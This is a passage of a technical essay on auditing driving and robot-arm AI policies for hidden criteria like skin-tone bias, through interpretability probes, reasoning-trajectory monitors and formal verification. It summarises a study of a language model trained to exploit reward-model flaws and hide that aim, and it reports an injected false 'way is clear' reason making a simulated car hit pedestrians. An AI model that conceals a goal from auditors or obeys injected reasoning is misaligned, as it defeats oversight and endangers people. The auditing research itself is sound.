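Motzkus and Bernhard worked with a larger planner, GTRS, which scores a fixed set of candidate trajectories. It has a separate output for each aspect of driving, including collisions, staying on the road, progress and obeying traffic lights. This allows a researcher to see which aspect a component affects. To measure the influence of component $i$ on output $f_h$, they replaced the component with its average value $\bar z_i$ and computed

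$$I_{h,i}=\mathbb{E}\,\big|\,f_h(z)-f_h(z^{\,i\leftarrow\bar z_i})\,\big| ,$$

the average size of the change in that output.

Components that respond to a car directly ahead influenced all the outputs, including the one for traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect a learned correlation, because a car close in front often means a junction. That would be a hidden, non-personal criterion. An auditor could test for it with a matched pair that few would have thought of, comparing a road without traffic lights with and without a car ahead. These components also differed in how they responded to the car's distance, type and colour. Nobody has shown that the car's colour changes the plan, but auditors now have a reason to test it.

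They then removed one component that lowered several scores at once and two others that were closely correlated with it. The table gives results on an extended version of the NAVSIM score, where 1 is best.

| | Autoencoder inserted | Three components set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
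| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The original planner without an autoencoder scored 0.524, so the net gain was about 0.07. The car drove more cautiously, with fewer collisions and less progress.

I doubt this shows that the three components were specifically harmful. Motzkus and Bernhard report no comparison with removing three random components. They do report scores for autoencoders of different sizes with nothing removed, and one scored 0.552, also better than the original planner. Some of the gain could therefore come from almost any disturbance that makes the planner more cautious. Setting random triples of components to zero a few dozen times would show whether removing these three helps more than removing three at random.

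### Evidence from robot arms

In work on robot arms, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, picked components whose activity changes at key moments of a task, such as when the gripper closes. In the OpenVLA model, setting one of these components to zero lowered the success rate from 68.0% to 48.8% on average, while setting a random component to zero made no difference.

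The same method gave different results in two parts of π0.5. In the part that processes images and instructions, removing any single component changed the success rate by less than 3 percentage points. In the part that generates movements, removing a top-ranked component nearly always stopped the robot from completing its task, and removing even a random one lowered the success rate by up to 23 points. Skin tone is presumably represented in the part that processes images, where removing one component has the least effect.

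Ahmed and colleagues fixed single components at a high value while the robot was working. In OpenVLA, this moved the arm in the direction the component's name predicted for 12 of 14 motion concepts. In π0.5, the arm moved along the predicted axis but in the opposite direction. Fixing the component named for movement in the positive x direction cut the share of such movements from 36% to 6%. The name correctly described when the component was active, and the component did affect the arm's movement. But an auditor who relied on the name would get the direction of the effect backwards, and in the case of skin tone could report that the car favours the people it disadvantages.

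### An audit for skin tone

The auditor takes frames in which the policy brakes for a pedestrian and edits each one into two versions, one with light skin and one with dark skin. She records the activity $h$ for both and trains the probe on these pairs. Clothing, light and street are the same in both versions, so the probe can't use them to tell the versions apart. She then tests the probe on people and streets that weren't in the training data.

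The fitted weights $w$ point in the direction in which the activity changes most usefully for telling the two versions apart. With $u=w/\lVert w\rVert$ and the average activity $\mu$, she removes that direction by computing

$$h'=h-\big[u\cdot(h-\mu)\big]\,u .$$

Every pedestrian now has the same value along $u$, and the rest of the activity is unchanged. The network then finishes its computation from $h'$.

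She should look at the gap in braking between the two versions of a frame. The plan may also shift for both versions together, for example because the direction carries information about contrast that the network needs to detect anyone. Such a shift shows that the direction affects the plan, but not that it causes unequal treatment.

She also has to repeat the procedure with random directions. Simply removing a random direction would be too gentle a comparison. In a vector of 384 numbers, a random direction carries on average 1/384 of the variance, or about 0.3%, and the probe's direction could carry much more. The fair comparison disturbs the activity by the same amount in a random direction $r$ of length one:

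$$h'_{\text{random}}=h-\big[u\cdot(h-\mu)\big]\,r .$$

Grant and colleagues used a control of this kind on a real robot arm. They recorded the activity of π0.5 during one task and inserted it during another. In one pairing of tasks, the arm carried out the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials, and in the reverse pairing it did so in 18 of 26. When they inserted a random disturbance of equal size instead, the arm carried out the recorded task in 0 of 25 and 1 of 23 trials.

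Suppose the car brakes 0.05 seconds later for the dark-skinned version of the pedestrian. When the auditor removes the probe's direction, the gap falls to 0.01 seconds, but removing any one of 19 random directions instead leaves it between 0.04 and 0.06. If the probe's direction were no better than a random one, there would be only a 1 in 20 chance that removing it shrank the gap the most. She can conclude that most of the delay depends on that direction. She should also train a probe for jacket colour and remove its direction, in case removing any visual detail of the pedestrian shrinks the gap.

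A second experiment needs no probe. She runs the dark-skinned version but copies in part of the activity from its light-skinned twin, then measures when braking starts. The share of the delay that passes through that part is

$$\frac{T_{\text{dark}}-T_{\text{copied}}}{T_{\text{dark}}-T_{\text{light}}} .$$

If braking starts after 0.50 seconds for dark skin, 0.45 for light skin and 0.46 with the copied activity, copying removes 80% of the difference. She can find roughly where the difference arises by copying different layers and regions in turn. If copying the activity of the early image layers around the pedestrian's face removes the delay, that only confirms that the information came from there. Copying the network's estimates of position and speed is more informative, if a probe can locate them. If that removes the delay, the difference probably arises in perception.

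Both experiments start from a gap in braking, so neither can reveal unequal treatment in a frame where the matched pair showed none. They can help explain a gap and perhaps repair it. An auditor with access to the training data may also be able to find its source. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes a group of components that became active when a robot arm recovered from a failed grasp. The researchers found the moments in the training recordings that activated this group, about 1.4% of the training data, and retrained the model so that it did not learn from them. The new model was much slower to reopen its gripper after a failed grasp but still did its normal task. The same approach might locate the recordings in which human drivers braked late.

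### Why finding nothing means little

If an auditor has no matched pairs, failing to find a component for skin tone in a driving network does not show that the network ignores skin tone. Neither does finding one, removing it, and seeing the plan stay the same.

The autoencoder doesn't capture all of the network's activity. Motzkus and Bernhard's chosen autoencoder reproduced 99.5% of the variance in the planner's activity, yet inserting it lowered the driving score from 0.524 to 0.496. In one layer of OpenVLA, Jin and colleagues reproduced 99.9% of the variance, but the robot's success rate fell from 68% to zero. OpenVLA chooses each movement from a fixed set of steps, so a small error can select the wrong step, and such errors add up. A feature that delays braking by a twentieth of a second could easily be in the 0.5% of variance missing from the planner's reconstruction.

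The network may also store the same information more than once. Grant and colleagues removed single components linked to a concept and found no effect on the task in 28 to 92% of cases, depending on the model. If a planner slows down when either of two components is active, removing only one changes nothing. The auditor has to remove both together to see the effect, and 384 components form 73,536 possible pairs.

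A sparse autoencoder can also split a gradual feature across several components. The study of recovery from failed grasps compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with a variant whose components are small groups of numbers instead of single numbers. The variant used one group for the state of the gripper, while the ordinary autoencoder used a separate component for each side of it. In 60 trials on a real robot, researchers edited a few components to make the arm pick up a different object from the one in the instruction. The arm did so in 93% of trials with the grouped variant and 75% with the ordinary one. Skin tone is also gradual, and its appearance changes with the light, so one component might cover only medium tones in sunshine. Removing that component would leave the treatment of everyone else unchanged.

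The probe above can also miss information that is present in the activity, because it can only add up weighted numbers. Suppose one number in the activity is $+1$ by day and $-1$ at night. A second number is $+1$ for dark skin and $-1$ for light skin by day, and the signs are reversed at night. Multiplying the two numbers recovers skin tone exactly. But if day and night are equally common for both groups, neither number alone is correlated with skin tone, and the probe does no better than chance. Later layers of the network can multiply, so they could use skin tone even when the probe misses it. A more flexible probe would find the feature, but it wouldn't give the auditor a single direction to remove, and it may compute something that the network never does.

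Finally, many components are never named. Motzkus and Bernhard consider a complete dictionary generally infeasible. Gagvani and colleagues left 125 of their 384 components out of the grouping because they were active in fewer than 0.5% of scenes (about 530 of 106,360). This suited their purpose, since rarely active components give unreliable correlations. But scenes in which a pedestrian is close enough for the camera to show skin tone may be about as rare. Their autoencoder also had only as many components as there are numbers in the network's activity, which limited its ability to separate features that share those numbers.

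### Planting a criterion

A negative result would mean more if the auditor's method had a known success rate. One way to measure that rate is to put a criterion into a network on purpose and see how often auditors who haven't been told about it find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could find a hidden objective in a language model. They trained the model to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find it.

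Researchers now use such games to compare tools. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes the usual approach, which is to measure how much better an auditor does with a tool than without it. It also warns that results can depend heavily on how the researchers trained the hidden behaviour into the model, and that it isn't clear whether they carry over to behaviour that arises on its own.

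The games it describes involve language models. Guo and colleagues tested CADET on shortcuts they had planted themselves, but they used a hand-written planner and no blind auditors. In a trial on a driving network, the organisers could train ten copies, tossing a coin for each to decide whether to alter its training data so that the car brakes later for some kind of pedestrian. The auditors would get the weights and have to say which copies have a hidden criterion and what it is. The unaltered copies are essential, because an auditor who reports a criterion every time would otherwise get a perfect score. An auditor who guesses would classify at least nine of the ten correctly only about 1% of the time.

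The organisers should also vary the size of the effect. Auditors might find a delay of 0.4 seconds every time but a delay of 0.05 seconds hardly ever. If they then found nothing in a real car, that would be some evidence against large delays but almost none against small ones.

How they plant the delay matters as well. The quick way is to train a finished network a little more on a few thousand altered clips, but this may leave a concentrated trace that is much easier to find than a habit learned gradually from human drivers. Altering the original recordings and training every copy from scratch would be more realistic. That is affordable for a network like the one Gagvani and colleagues built, which learned from 250,000 samples on four graphics processors. It would be very expensive for a model the size of Alpamayo, and a method that works on the small network might not work on the large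 one.

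## Do a driving model's stated reasons explain its actions?

Examining a network's internal activity requires access to its weights and a lot of work. A driving VLA also produces short explanations that anyone can read, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk." If these explanations reliably gave the cause of each action, an auditor could search millions of them for hidden criteria.

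### One sentence, then a trajectory

The Alpamayo models write a single sentence and then compute a trajectory. A model called AutoVLA writes a longer, structured text before it picks its movements, and another, ORION, answers questions about the scene and compresses the result into one internal vector for its planner. All of them work in two steps:

$$c\sim p(c\mid x),\qquad a\sim p(a\mid c,x),$$

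where $x$ stands for the camera images and other inputs, $c$ for the text and $a$ for the trajectory. Because $x$ appears in the second step too, the trajectory can respond to something in the images that the text leaves out.

The auditor needs to know whether the trajectory depends on the text and whether the text identifies what in the scene caused the action. A model could meet the first condition without meeting the second. Suppose it writes "keep speed since nobody needs attention" more often when the pedestrian has dark skin, and then keeps its speed. The text controls the car, but a reader couldn't tell from it that skin tone influenced what the model wrote.

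The training data also limits what the text can reveal. *Alpamayo-R1* describes how labellers, mostly models such as GPT-5, wrote the example sentences. They listed possible causes visible in the two seconds before a decision, checked the next six seconds to see what the driver did, and wrote a reason that connected the two. Each sentence is therefore an outsider's guess at why the driver acted. The category for cars that don't yield to someone who wants to cross allows only two explanations, that the car has the right of way or that the person is letting it pass. If a driver went past a Black pedestrian but would have stopped for a White one, the label would probably give one of these explanations, and the driving model would learn the habit together with an innocent reason for it.

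### Rewriting the reason

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether a model's trajectory depends on its stated reason. They had each of four models write a reason for its action in a scene, edited that reason, and had the model compute a trajectory from the edited reason and the original images. They used 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 driving events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset.

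One edit deleted the text, and another replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length. The other three changed the decision. "Swap" inserted a decision from another scene, "mistake" had a language model rewrite the decision (for example, changing a nudge left to a nudge right), and "negate" used a fixed template to reverse it.

A model might react to any change of wording, so the team also paraphrased each reason without changing its meaning. They subtracted the paraphrase's effect from that of each edit $T$:

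$$\Delta_T=\bar D(a_T,\,a_{\text{own}})-\bar D(a_{\text{paraphrase}},\,a_{\text{own}}),$$

where $a_{\text{own}}$ is the trajectory that follows from the model's own text. As a yardstick, they measured how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives average displacements in metres.

| Model and data | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
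| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION need some text but respond little to its meaning. Removing the text's content shifted their plans about 16% as much as blanking the cameras did, while changing the decision stated in the text shifted them only about 3% as much. Alpamayo-R1 responded clearly to just one of the three changed decisions. Alpamayo 1.5 responded to all three, with shifts 14 to 19% as large as those from blanking the cameras.

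However, deleting Alpamayo 1.5's stated reason moved its plan only half a centimetre further than paraphrasing it did. A false reason can evidently push this model off course, but its own reason seems to add little to what it already gets from the images.

Even the larger effects are much smaller than they would be if the plan fully followed the stated reason. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes hard for a pedestrian stops within about 20 metres, while one that keeps going covers 89 metres in the 6.4 seconds that Alpamayo plans ahead. Negating the reason moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's plan by an average of about 2 metres. Many of the scenes were probably slower or involved only a small sideways movement, so the expected shift would be smaller, and an average can hide a few scenes in which the plan did follow the negated reason.

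### Removing the object the model named

The same team tested whether a model's stated reasons change when the scene changes. They picked scenes in which the reason named one removable object, such as a stopped truck, and erased the object from every camera view, along with its shadow and reflections. They then had the model generate a new reason and trajectory. They tested 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

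None of the new reasons described the erased object as still there, so the text does depend on what the cameras show. But the new trajectory didn't always match the new reason. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 first planned to nudge right around a truck. With the truck gone, its stated reason was to nudge left because of another vehicle, but its planned path was nearly the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often such mismatches occurred.

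In unedited scenes where the stated reason announced a move to the left or right, AutoVLA's path ended on the announced side in 187 of 202 scenes from DriveLM and 66 of 74 from PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo 1.5's path did so in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, no better than chance.

This comparison is probably unfair to the Alpamayo models. It appears to measure sideways movement against the direction the car was facing at the start, which works for a turn at a junction but not for a nudge on a bend. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) give an example in which Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a trash bin. Its path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the initial heading, but only because the road curved right. The car actually moved from 0.96 metres right of the lane's centre to 0.54 metres left of it, which matched its stated plan.

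### Evidence that the text can steer

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a stronger link in Alpamayo 1.5 when they let the car drive. On an empty simulated road, they replaced the model's reason at every step with one about a car ahead. This shortened the distance a single plan covered in its first two seconds by only 0.39 metres, but after 5.9 seconds of driving with the false reason, the car had travelled 20.1 metres less than usual. Effects that look small in one plan, like those in the table above, can therefore add up if the same reason keeps appearing in the text.

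Nguyen and colleagues also put obstacles in the simulated road and inserted a false statement that the way was clear. Without the statement, Alpamayo 1.5 always stopped. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it stopped for a stationary car every time. The model learned from real footage, and they expect its text to matter less there than in a simulator whose images are unfamiliar to it.

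ORION gave the opposite result. Its text and its driving agreed more often than Alpamayo's in most situations. But when the researchers took a text that made ORION slow down and shuffled the words into nonsense, the car slowed by the same amount. Repeating the single word "depicts" slowed it almost twice as much as the original text. The text and the driving probably agreed because both responded to the same images. An auditor who measured only agreement would have wrongly trusted ORION's explanations over Alpamayo's.

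In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found no influence of text on Alpamayo 1.5 in a masking experiment. They used one scene, in which the car accelerates through a green light, and replaced the model's stated reason with five alternatives: caution for a pedestrian, emergency braking for a red light, fast acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. They repeated this while hiding the camera images, the record of the car's motion, or both. If the text mattered, the five planned paths should have diverged.

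Alpamayo 1.5's paths stayed together in every setting. OpenREAD, another driving VLA, produced paths that spread apart only when the images were missing. Two general-purpose models also ignored the text as long as they had images, and produced nonsense without them. When the researchers hid the reason but kept the other inputs, Alpamayo 1.5's plan stayed the same, which fits the half-centimetre that Manalu and colleagues measured.

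The rest of the Alpamayo result conflicts with the other two studies, which are more convincing because they cover far more than one scene. It is also strange that the text had no effect even when the model had no other information to use. This may be because the replacement text never reached the part of the model that computes the trajectory. That part uses stored internal activity, which has to be recomputed after every edit, as Nguyen and colleagues did.

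### Do models that understand causes drive better?

The main part of CausalDriveBench tests whether models can identify which things in a scene affect the car. It labels each visible object as active, dormant or a distractor. A green light that lets the car proceed is active. A pedestrian beside the crosswalk is dormant, because she could affect the car by stepping into the road. A van parked out of the way is a distractor. Chembu and colleagues used these labels to build 7,285 questions, such as whether removing the van would change what the car does. A language model drafted the labels, and human reviewers corrected them in 46% of the scenes.

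Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model, did best of the 13 models tested, answering 70.6% of questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 36.9%, and three other driving models also scored below chance. Answers in the wrong format counted as errors, so some of these low scores may reflect poor instruction-following.

The benchmark also has 1,000 reference trajectories for altered scenes, where the model might have to plan as if a green light had been red. ORION repeated its original plan in 98.7% of these tests, and only WiseAD adjusted sensibly in nearly half. But the change is described in text while the cameras still show a green light, so a model that follows its cameras rather than the text isn't necessarily reasoning badly.

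Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions barely correlated (−0.1) with how closely the models' ordinary plans matched the human driver's. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.5. A correlation across models also can't show whether any one model acts on the reasons it gives. Still, the result means an auditor shouldn't take good answers about causes as a sign of good planning, or the reverse.

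### Comparing text and trajectory on the road

Even if a stated reason doesn't cause the action, a mismatch between the two could be a useful warning. Yu and colleagues built monitors that compare them while the car drives. They collected 150 pairs of reasons and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5 and first judged the reasons by hand. A third were unusable, mostly because they described something that wasn't there, such as a vehicle ahead that was really in the next lane. In 26 of the 100 pairs with sound reasons, the trajectory didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre.

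The simplest monitor converts both the text and the path into standard labels and checks whether they match. Better monitors give a language model the text and a list of positions and speeds. The best also describe the path relative to the lane, which prevents mistakes like the one with the trash bin. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, this version caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised 4 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.82, compared with 0.38 for the label-matching monitor.

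The driving model makes ten plans a second, and most of the judges are too slow to check every one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 3.75 seconds per check. A model that outputs probabilities instead of text took 0.10 seconds, but its F1 score was only 0.65.

Trajectories that were inconsistent with the model's stated reasoning were unsafe more often than consistent ones (7 of 26, compared with 2 of 74). The best monitor flagged all 7 unsafe inconsistent trajectories, along with 18 of the 91 safe trajectories. This kind of check can catch a car that steers into the kerb when its stated plan is to change lanes, or speeds up when its stated plan is to yield.

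Checking whether the stated reason matches the action would hardly ever catch discrimination. If the car drives past someone at the kerb and the text reads "keep speed since the lane is clear," the reason matches the action. If the car brakes for two pedestrians but a tenth of a second later for one of them, "slow down for the pedestrian" is accurate both times. The language-model judges are also given the car's path only at 0.8-second intervals, eight times as long as that delay.

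### Training the text and the action to agree

Developers can reward a model when its stated reason matches its trajectory. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that reinforcement learning with such a reward raised consistency by 37%. According to Manalu and colleagues, the public Alpamayo-R1 weights didn't go through this training stage but the Alpamayo 1.5 weights did, which may be why the newer model responds more to its text. Nguyen and colleagues also found that Alpamayo 1.5 responds three to five times as strongly as Alpamayo-R1, but they note that it has a better base model and more training data too.

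A model rewarded for agreement between its text and its plan can change the plan to fit the text, or write text that fits the plan it would have made anyway. Chembu and colleagues suspect that the reward also makes models worse at answering their questions. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 33.7 points below Cosmos-Reason-2, which they treat as its parent model. OpenREAD, whose training rewarded correct answers separately from trajectories, scored only 2.3 points below its own parent. This explanation is a guess, because they compared only three reward designs and retrained none of the models.

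*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) uses a stricter reward, based on a critic trained to check five links. These include whether the description fits the scene, whether the justification follows from the description, and whether the trajectory carries out the decision. On drives in Germany, a planner trained with this critic passed all five checks 61.4% of the time, compared with 43.4% for one trained only to match human trajectories. Its average trajectory error was slightly higher, at 4.32 metres versus 4.17.

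They also painted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their planner's text and trajectory were both correct in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The paper presents this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but it amounts to about five scenes versus three.

Foutter and colleagues explain that if a model computes its plan through its written explanation, a perfect checker will find the two consistent. But consistency doesn't prove that the plan came from the explanation, because a model can write a flawless explanation while computing the plan directly from the images. *Counterfactual VLA* has the model write down a planned action, consider what could go wrong and correct the action before producing the trajectory. An auditor would still have to edit those corrections to find out whether the trajectory follows them.

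### What an auditor can still use

When a model gives an odd reason for its action, the auditor has a good lead to test. If the model writes that it is slowing for a billboard, she can erase the billboard and see whether the plan changes. But she should expect some false leads, because most of the driving models in CausalDriveBench were worse at questions about distractors than at questions about objects that mattered.

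The text can also help explain a difference she has already found with matched pairs. She keeps the dark-skinned image of a pedestrian and copies over only the reason the model wrote for the light-skinned version, not the internal activity. If that shortens a delay of 0.05 seconds to 0.04, about a fifth of the delay passes through the text, provided that a paraphrase of the original reason doesn't have the same effect. If the two reasons were identical word for word, the text plays no part in the delay, and the model used a criterion that its stated reason left out.

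Without such a pair, we can learn very little from a text that doesn't mention skin tone. The texts are short and often omit much more obvious things. Nguyen and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5 failed to mention a pedestrian standing in the lane 10 to 20 metres away about a quarter of the time, in scenes where the pedestrian was the only thing that mattered. They also cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, in which cues that language models never mentioned in their written reasoning shifted the models' answers by up to 36%.

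How much silence should count depends on how often a model that used skin tone would mention it:

$$\frac{P(\text{used}\mid\text{silent})}{P(\text{unused}\mid\text{silent})}=\frac{P(\text{used})}{P(\text{unused})}\times\frac{P(\text{silent}\mid\text{used})}{P(\text{silent}\mid\text{unused})}.$$

If such a model mentioned skin tone in 1% of its texts and a model that didn't use skin tone never mentioned it, 500 independent texts without a mention would cut the odds of use by a factor of about 150. If such a model never mentioned skin tone either, the last fraction would be 1, and even a million texts without a mention would leave the odds unchanged. The second case seems closer to the truth for a model whose training sentences never gave skin tone as a reason. Nobody appears to have measured the rate for a driving model. Researchers could do so by planting such a criterion in a model without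 changing the example sentences, then counting how often the model's stated reasons mention it.

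## Can independence from a feature be proved or built in?

Matched pairs, track trials and experiments on a network's internal activity all examine a policy in scenes that somebody picked. A policy that treats two pedestrians alike in 10,000 matched pairs may still treat them differently in the next one. A formal proof would cover every scene at once. If $s(a,z)$ is again a scene in which the feature has the value $a$ and $z$ stands for everything else, the property to prove is

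$$\big\lVert \pi(s(a,z))-\pi(s(a',z))\big\rVert\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } z \text{ and any two values } a,a'.$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference in action that the auditor will ignore. Developers can also try to build the property in by keeping the feature away from the part of the system that chooses the action.

### Searching for a counterexample

A verifier is a program that tries to prove such a property. It takes two copies of the network, gives both the same $z$ but different values of the feature, and searches for inputs at which the outputs differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If it finds some, the auditor has a counterexample that she can run herself. If it proves there are none, the property holds.

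The search can be exhaustive because many networks consist only of weighted sums and ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero. Take an invented network that computes braking force from the distance $d$ to a pedestrian and the pedestrian's skin tone $a$, which runs from 0 to 1:

$$b=\max(0,\,30-d)+\max(0,\,2a-d).$$

Skin tone has no effect when $d$ is between 5 and 50 metres, although someone who saw its weight of 2 might conclude that it does. In that range $2a-d$ is at most $-3$, so the second ReLU is always off. The first ReLU can be on or off, so the verifier splits the problem into distances below and above 30 metres. In each case the first term is the same in both copies and cancels out.

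The proof holds only for the range of inputs the auditor specified. It would fail if she allowed distances down to 1 metre, where the braking force is 30 for $a=1$ and 29 for $a=0$.

### The aircraft networks

The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu is the standard test case for verifiers. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of its 45 networks. The system has seven inputs, but its designers trained a separate network for each combination of two of them (the time until loss of vertical separation and the previous advisory), so each network takes only the other five, all numerical. Each network scores the five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

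Each network has 300 ReLUs, which allow about $10^{90}$ combinations of on and off. Reluplex avoids trying most of them. It starts with values that violate some of the network's equations and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits the problem into "on" and "off" cases for a ReLU only after repairing that ReLU five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of each value, which often shows that a ReLU can only be on or can only be off. After Reluplex had split about a tenth of the ReLUs, this narrowing often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

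| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 | Proved for all | 11 |
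| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 |

The 35 counterexamples were acceptable, because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample in the last row was a fault, because the network's output differed from the lookup table it was meant to approximate. Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix it.

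None of these properties compares two values of a feature. Katz and colleagues came closest by placing two copies of a network side by side to prove that similar inputs always lead to similar scores. This method doubles the number of ReLUs and covers all inputs instead of one region, and they managed it only for small networks.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results of an annual contest in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The contest used the same ten ACAS Xu properties and applied the first four to all 45 networks, for a total of 186 problems. Three tools solved all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours per proof for the first property in the table. A tool called PyRAT solved each of the first 45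 problems, which apparently test the same property, in under 3 seconds, though newer hardware accounts for some of the difference.

Until this year, the competition's standard format couldn't directly express a question about two runs of the same network, which is what independence requires. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Daggitt, 2026) presents a new version with a more expressive language, and the competition included two new ACAS Xu problem sets that need it. One tool, α,β-CROWN, solved all 100 problems in about 100 seconds or less each. It found 46 proofs and 4 counterexamples in the "isomorphic" set, and 50 counterexamples in the "monotonic" set. Ladner and colleagues don't describe the sets, but judging by the names, the first seems to compare similar networks and the second seems to check that an output only ever moves one way as an input rises. If so, proving independence for a network of this size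 is probably practical now.

Verifiers also produce errors. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but an auditor has to trust the verifier when it reports that none exists. One competitor, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one such answer. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

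Rounding also causes tools to disagree. In a set of 50 problems on adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs while two other tools reported 17 counterexamples, so at least one problem received both a proof and a counterexample. The rules allow this when a counterexample works only within a tolerance of 0.0001. A discrepancy of that size would hardly matter for braking, but an auditor should choose an $\varepsilon$ that allows for it.

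### Fairness proofs for small classifiers

Researchers have proved independence from protected attributes for networks that classify people from tabular data. In *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019) present a method that gives a definite guarantee when it succeeds and otherwise describes and quantifies the bias. Biswas (2022), in *Fairify*, tested a similar approach on 25 networks. Fairify needs white-box access because it simplifies each network before searching for two similar people whom the network treats differently. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) points out that verification doesn't make an unfair network fairer.

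These proofs are feasible because sex or race is a column in the table, so "the same person with a different sex" has an exact meaning. A developer could also make the property trivially true by deleting the column. In either case, the network may still use occupation as a proxy for sex, because the property holds occupation fixed.

### Why the method stalls on camera images

Verifiers can handle some large image networks. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in a set about VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but it solved only 38 of 60 deliberately hard problems about classifiers of small images. Also, a typical image property states only that the answer stays the same when each pixel changes slightly, often by one step on a brightness scale of 255. Darkening someone's skin can change pixels by dozens of steps, which such a property would not cover.

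The greater difficulty is specifying for the verifier which images differ only in skin tone. The auditor could let every skin pixel vary independently by up to 60 steps. This range would include the images she wants, but also images in which the face is a chequerboard or blends into the wall behind it. A good policy might react to those, so the proof would probably fail for reasons unrelated to skin tone.

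She could instead darken all the skin pixels by the same amount and let only that amount vary. For one frame and a small enough network, the verifier might then prove that no shade in the range changes the plan, whereas a matched-pair test checks only a few shades. But the proof would cover only a crude edit, because highlights and shadows on real skin change differently. It would also cover only that frame, and *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to mathematically model the range of images a system might encounter.

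### Proofs over generated images

One way around this is to replace the camera with a generative model, a network that produces images from a few numbers. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) did this for a controller that steers an aircraft on the ground. Two of the numbers gave the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading, and two more represented all other variation in the images. The generator and controller together form one network with four inputs, about as many as ACAS Xu. The study proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway from a large region of starting positions. The proof covers only images the generator can produce, which may not include a wet runway, for example.

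In *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to skin tone. They used a generative model that converts a photograph $x$ into a list of numbers $E(x)$ and back without loss. Subtracting the average list for other faces from the average list for pale faces gave a direction $v$ that changes skin tone. The images of one person that differ only in skin tone then become a line segment:

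$$S(x)=\{E(x)+t\,v:\ |t|\le r\}.$$

To certify that a classifier gives the same answer along the whole segment, the team added random noise to its input many times and took the most common answer. The guarantee therefore applies to this noise-averaged classifier and holds with high probability, not certainty. For an ordinary network that detects smiles, they could certify 0.6% of 312 test faces. For the other faces, the method couldn't rule out that skin tone changes the answer.

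The result also depended heavily on what counted as a change of skin tone. Computing the direction and its range another way raised the certified share for an ordinary network to 34.0%. Peychev and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates may not carry over from the generative model to the real world. Certifying one face took up to 6 seconds, so a car couldn't certify every plan this way.

### Keeping the feature from the planner

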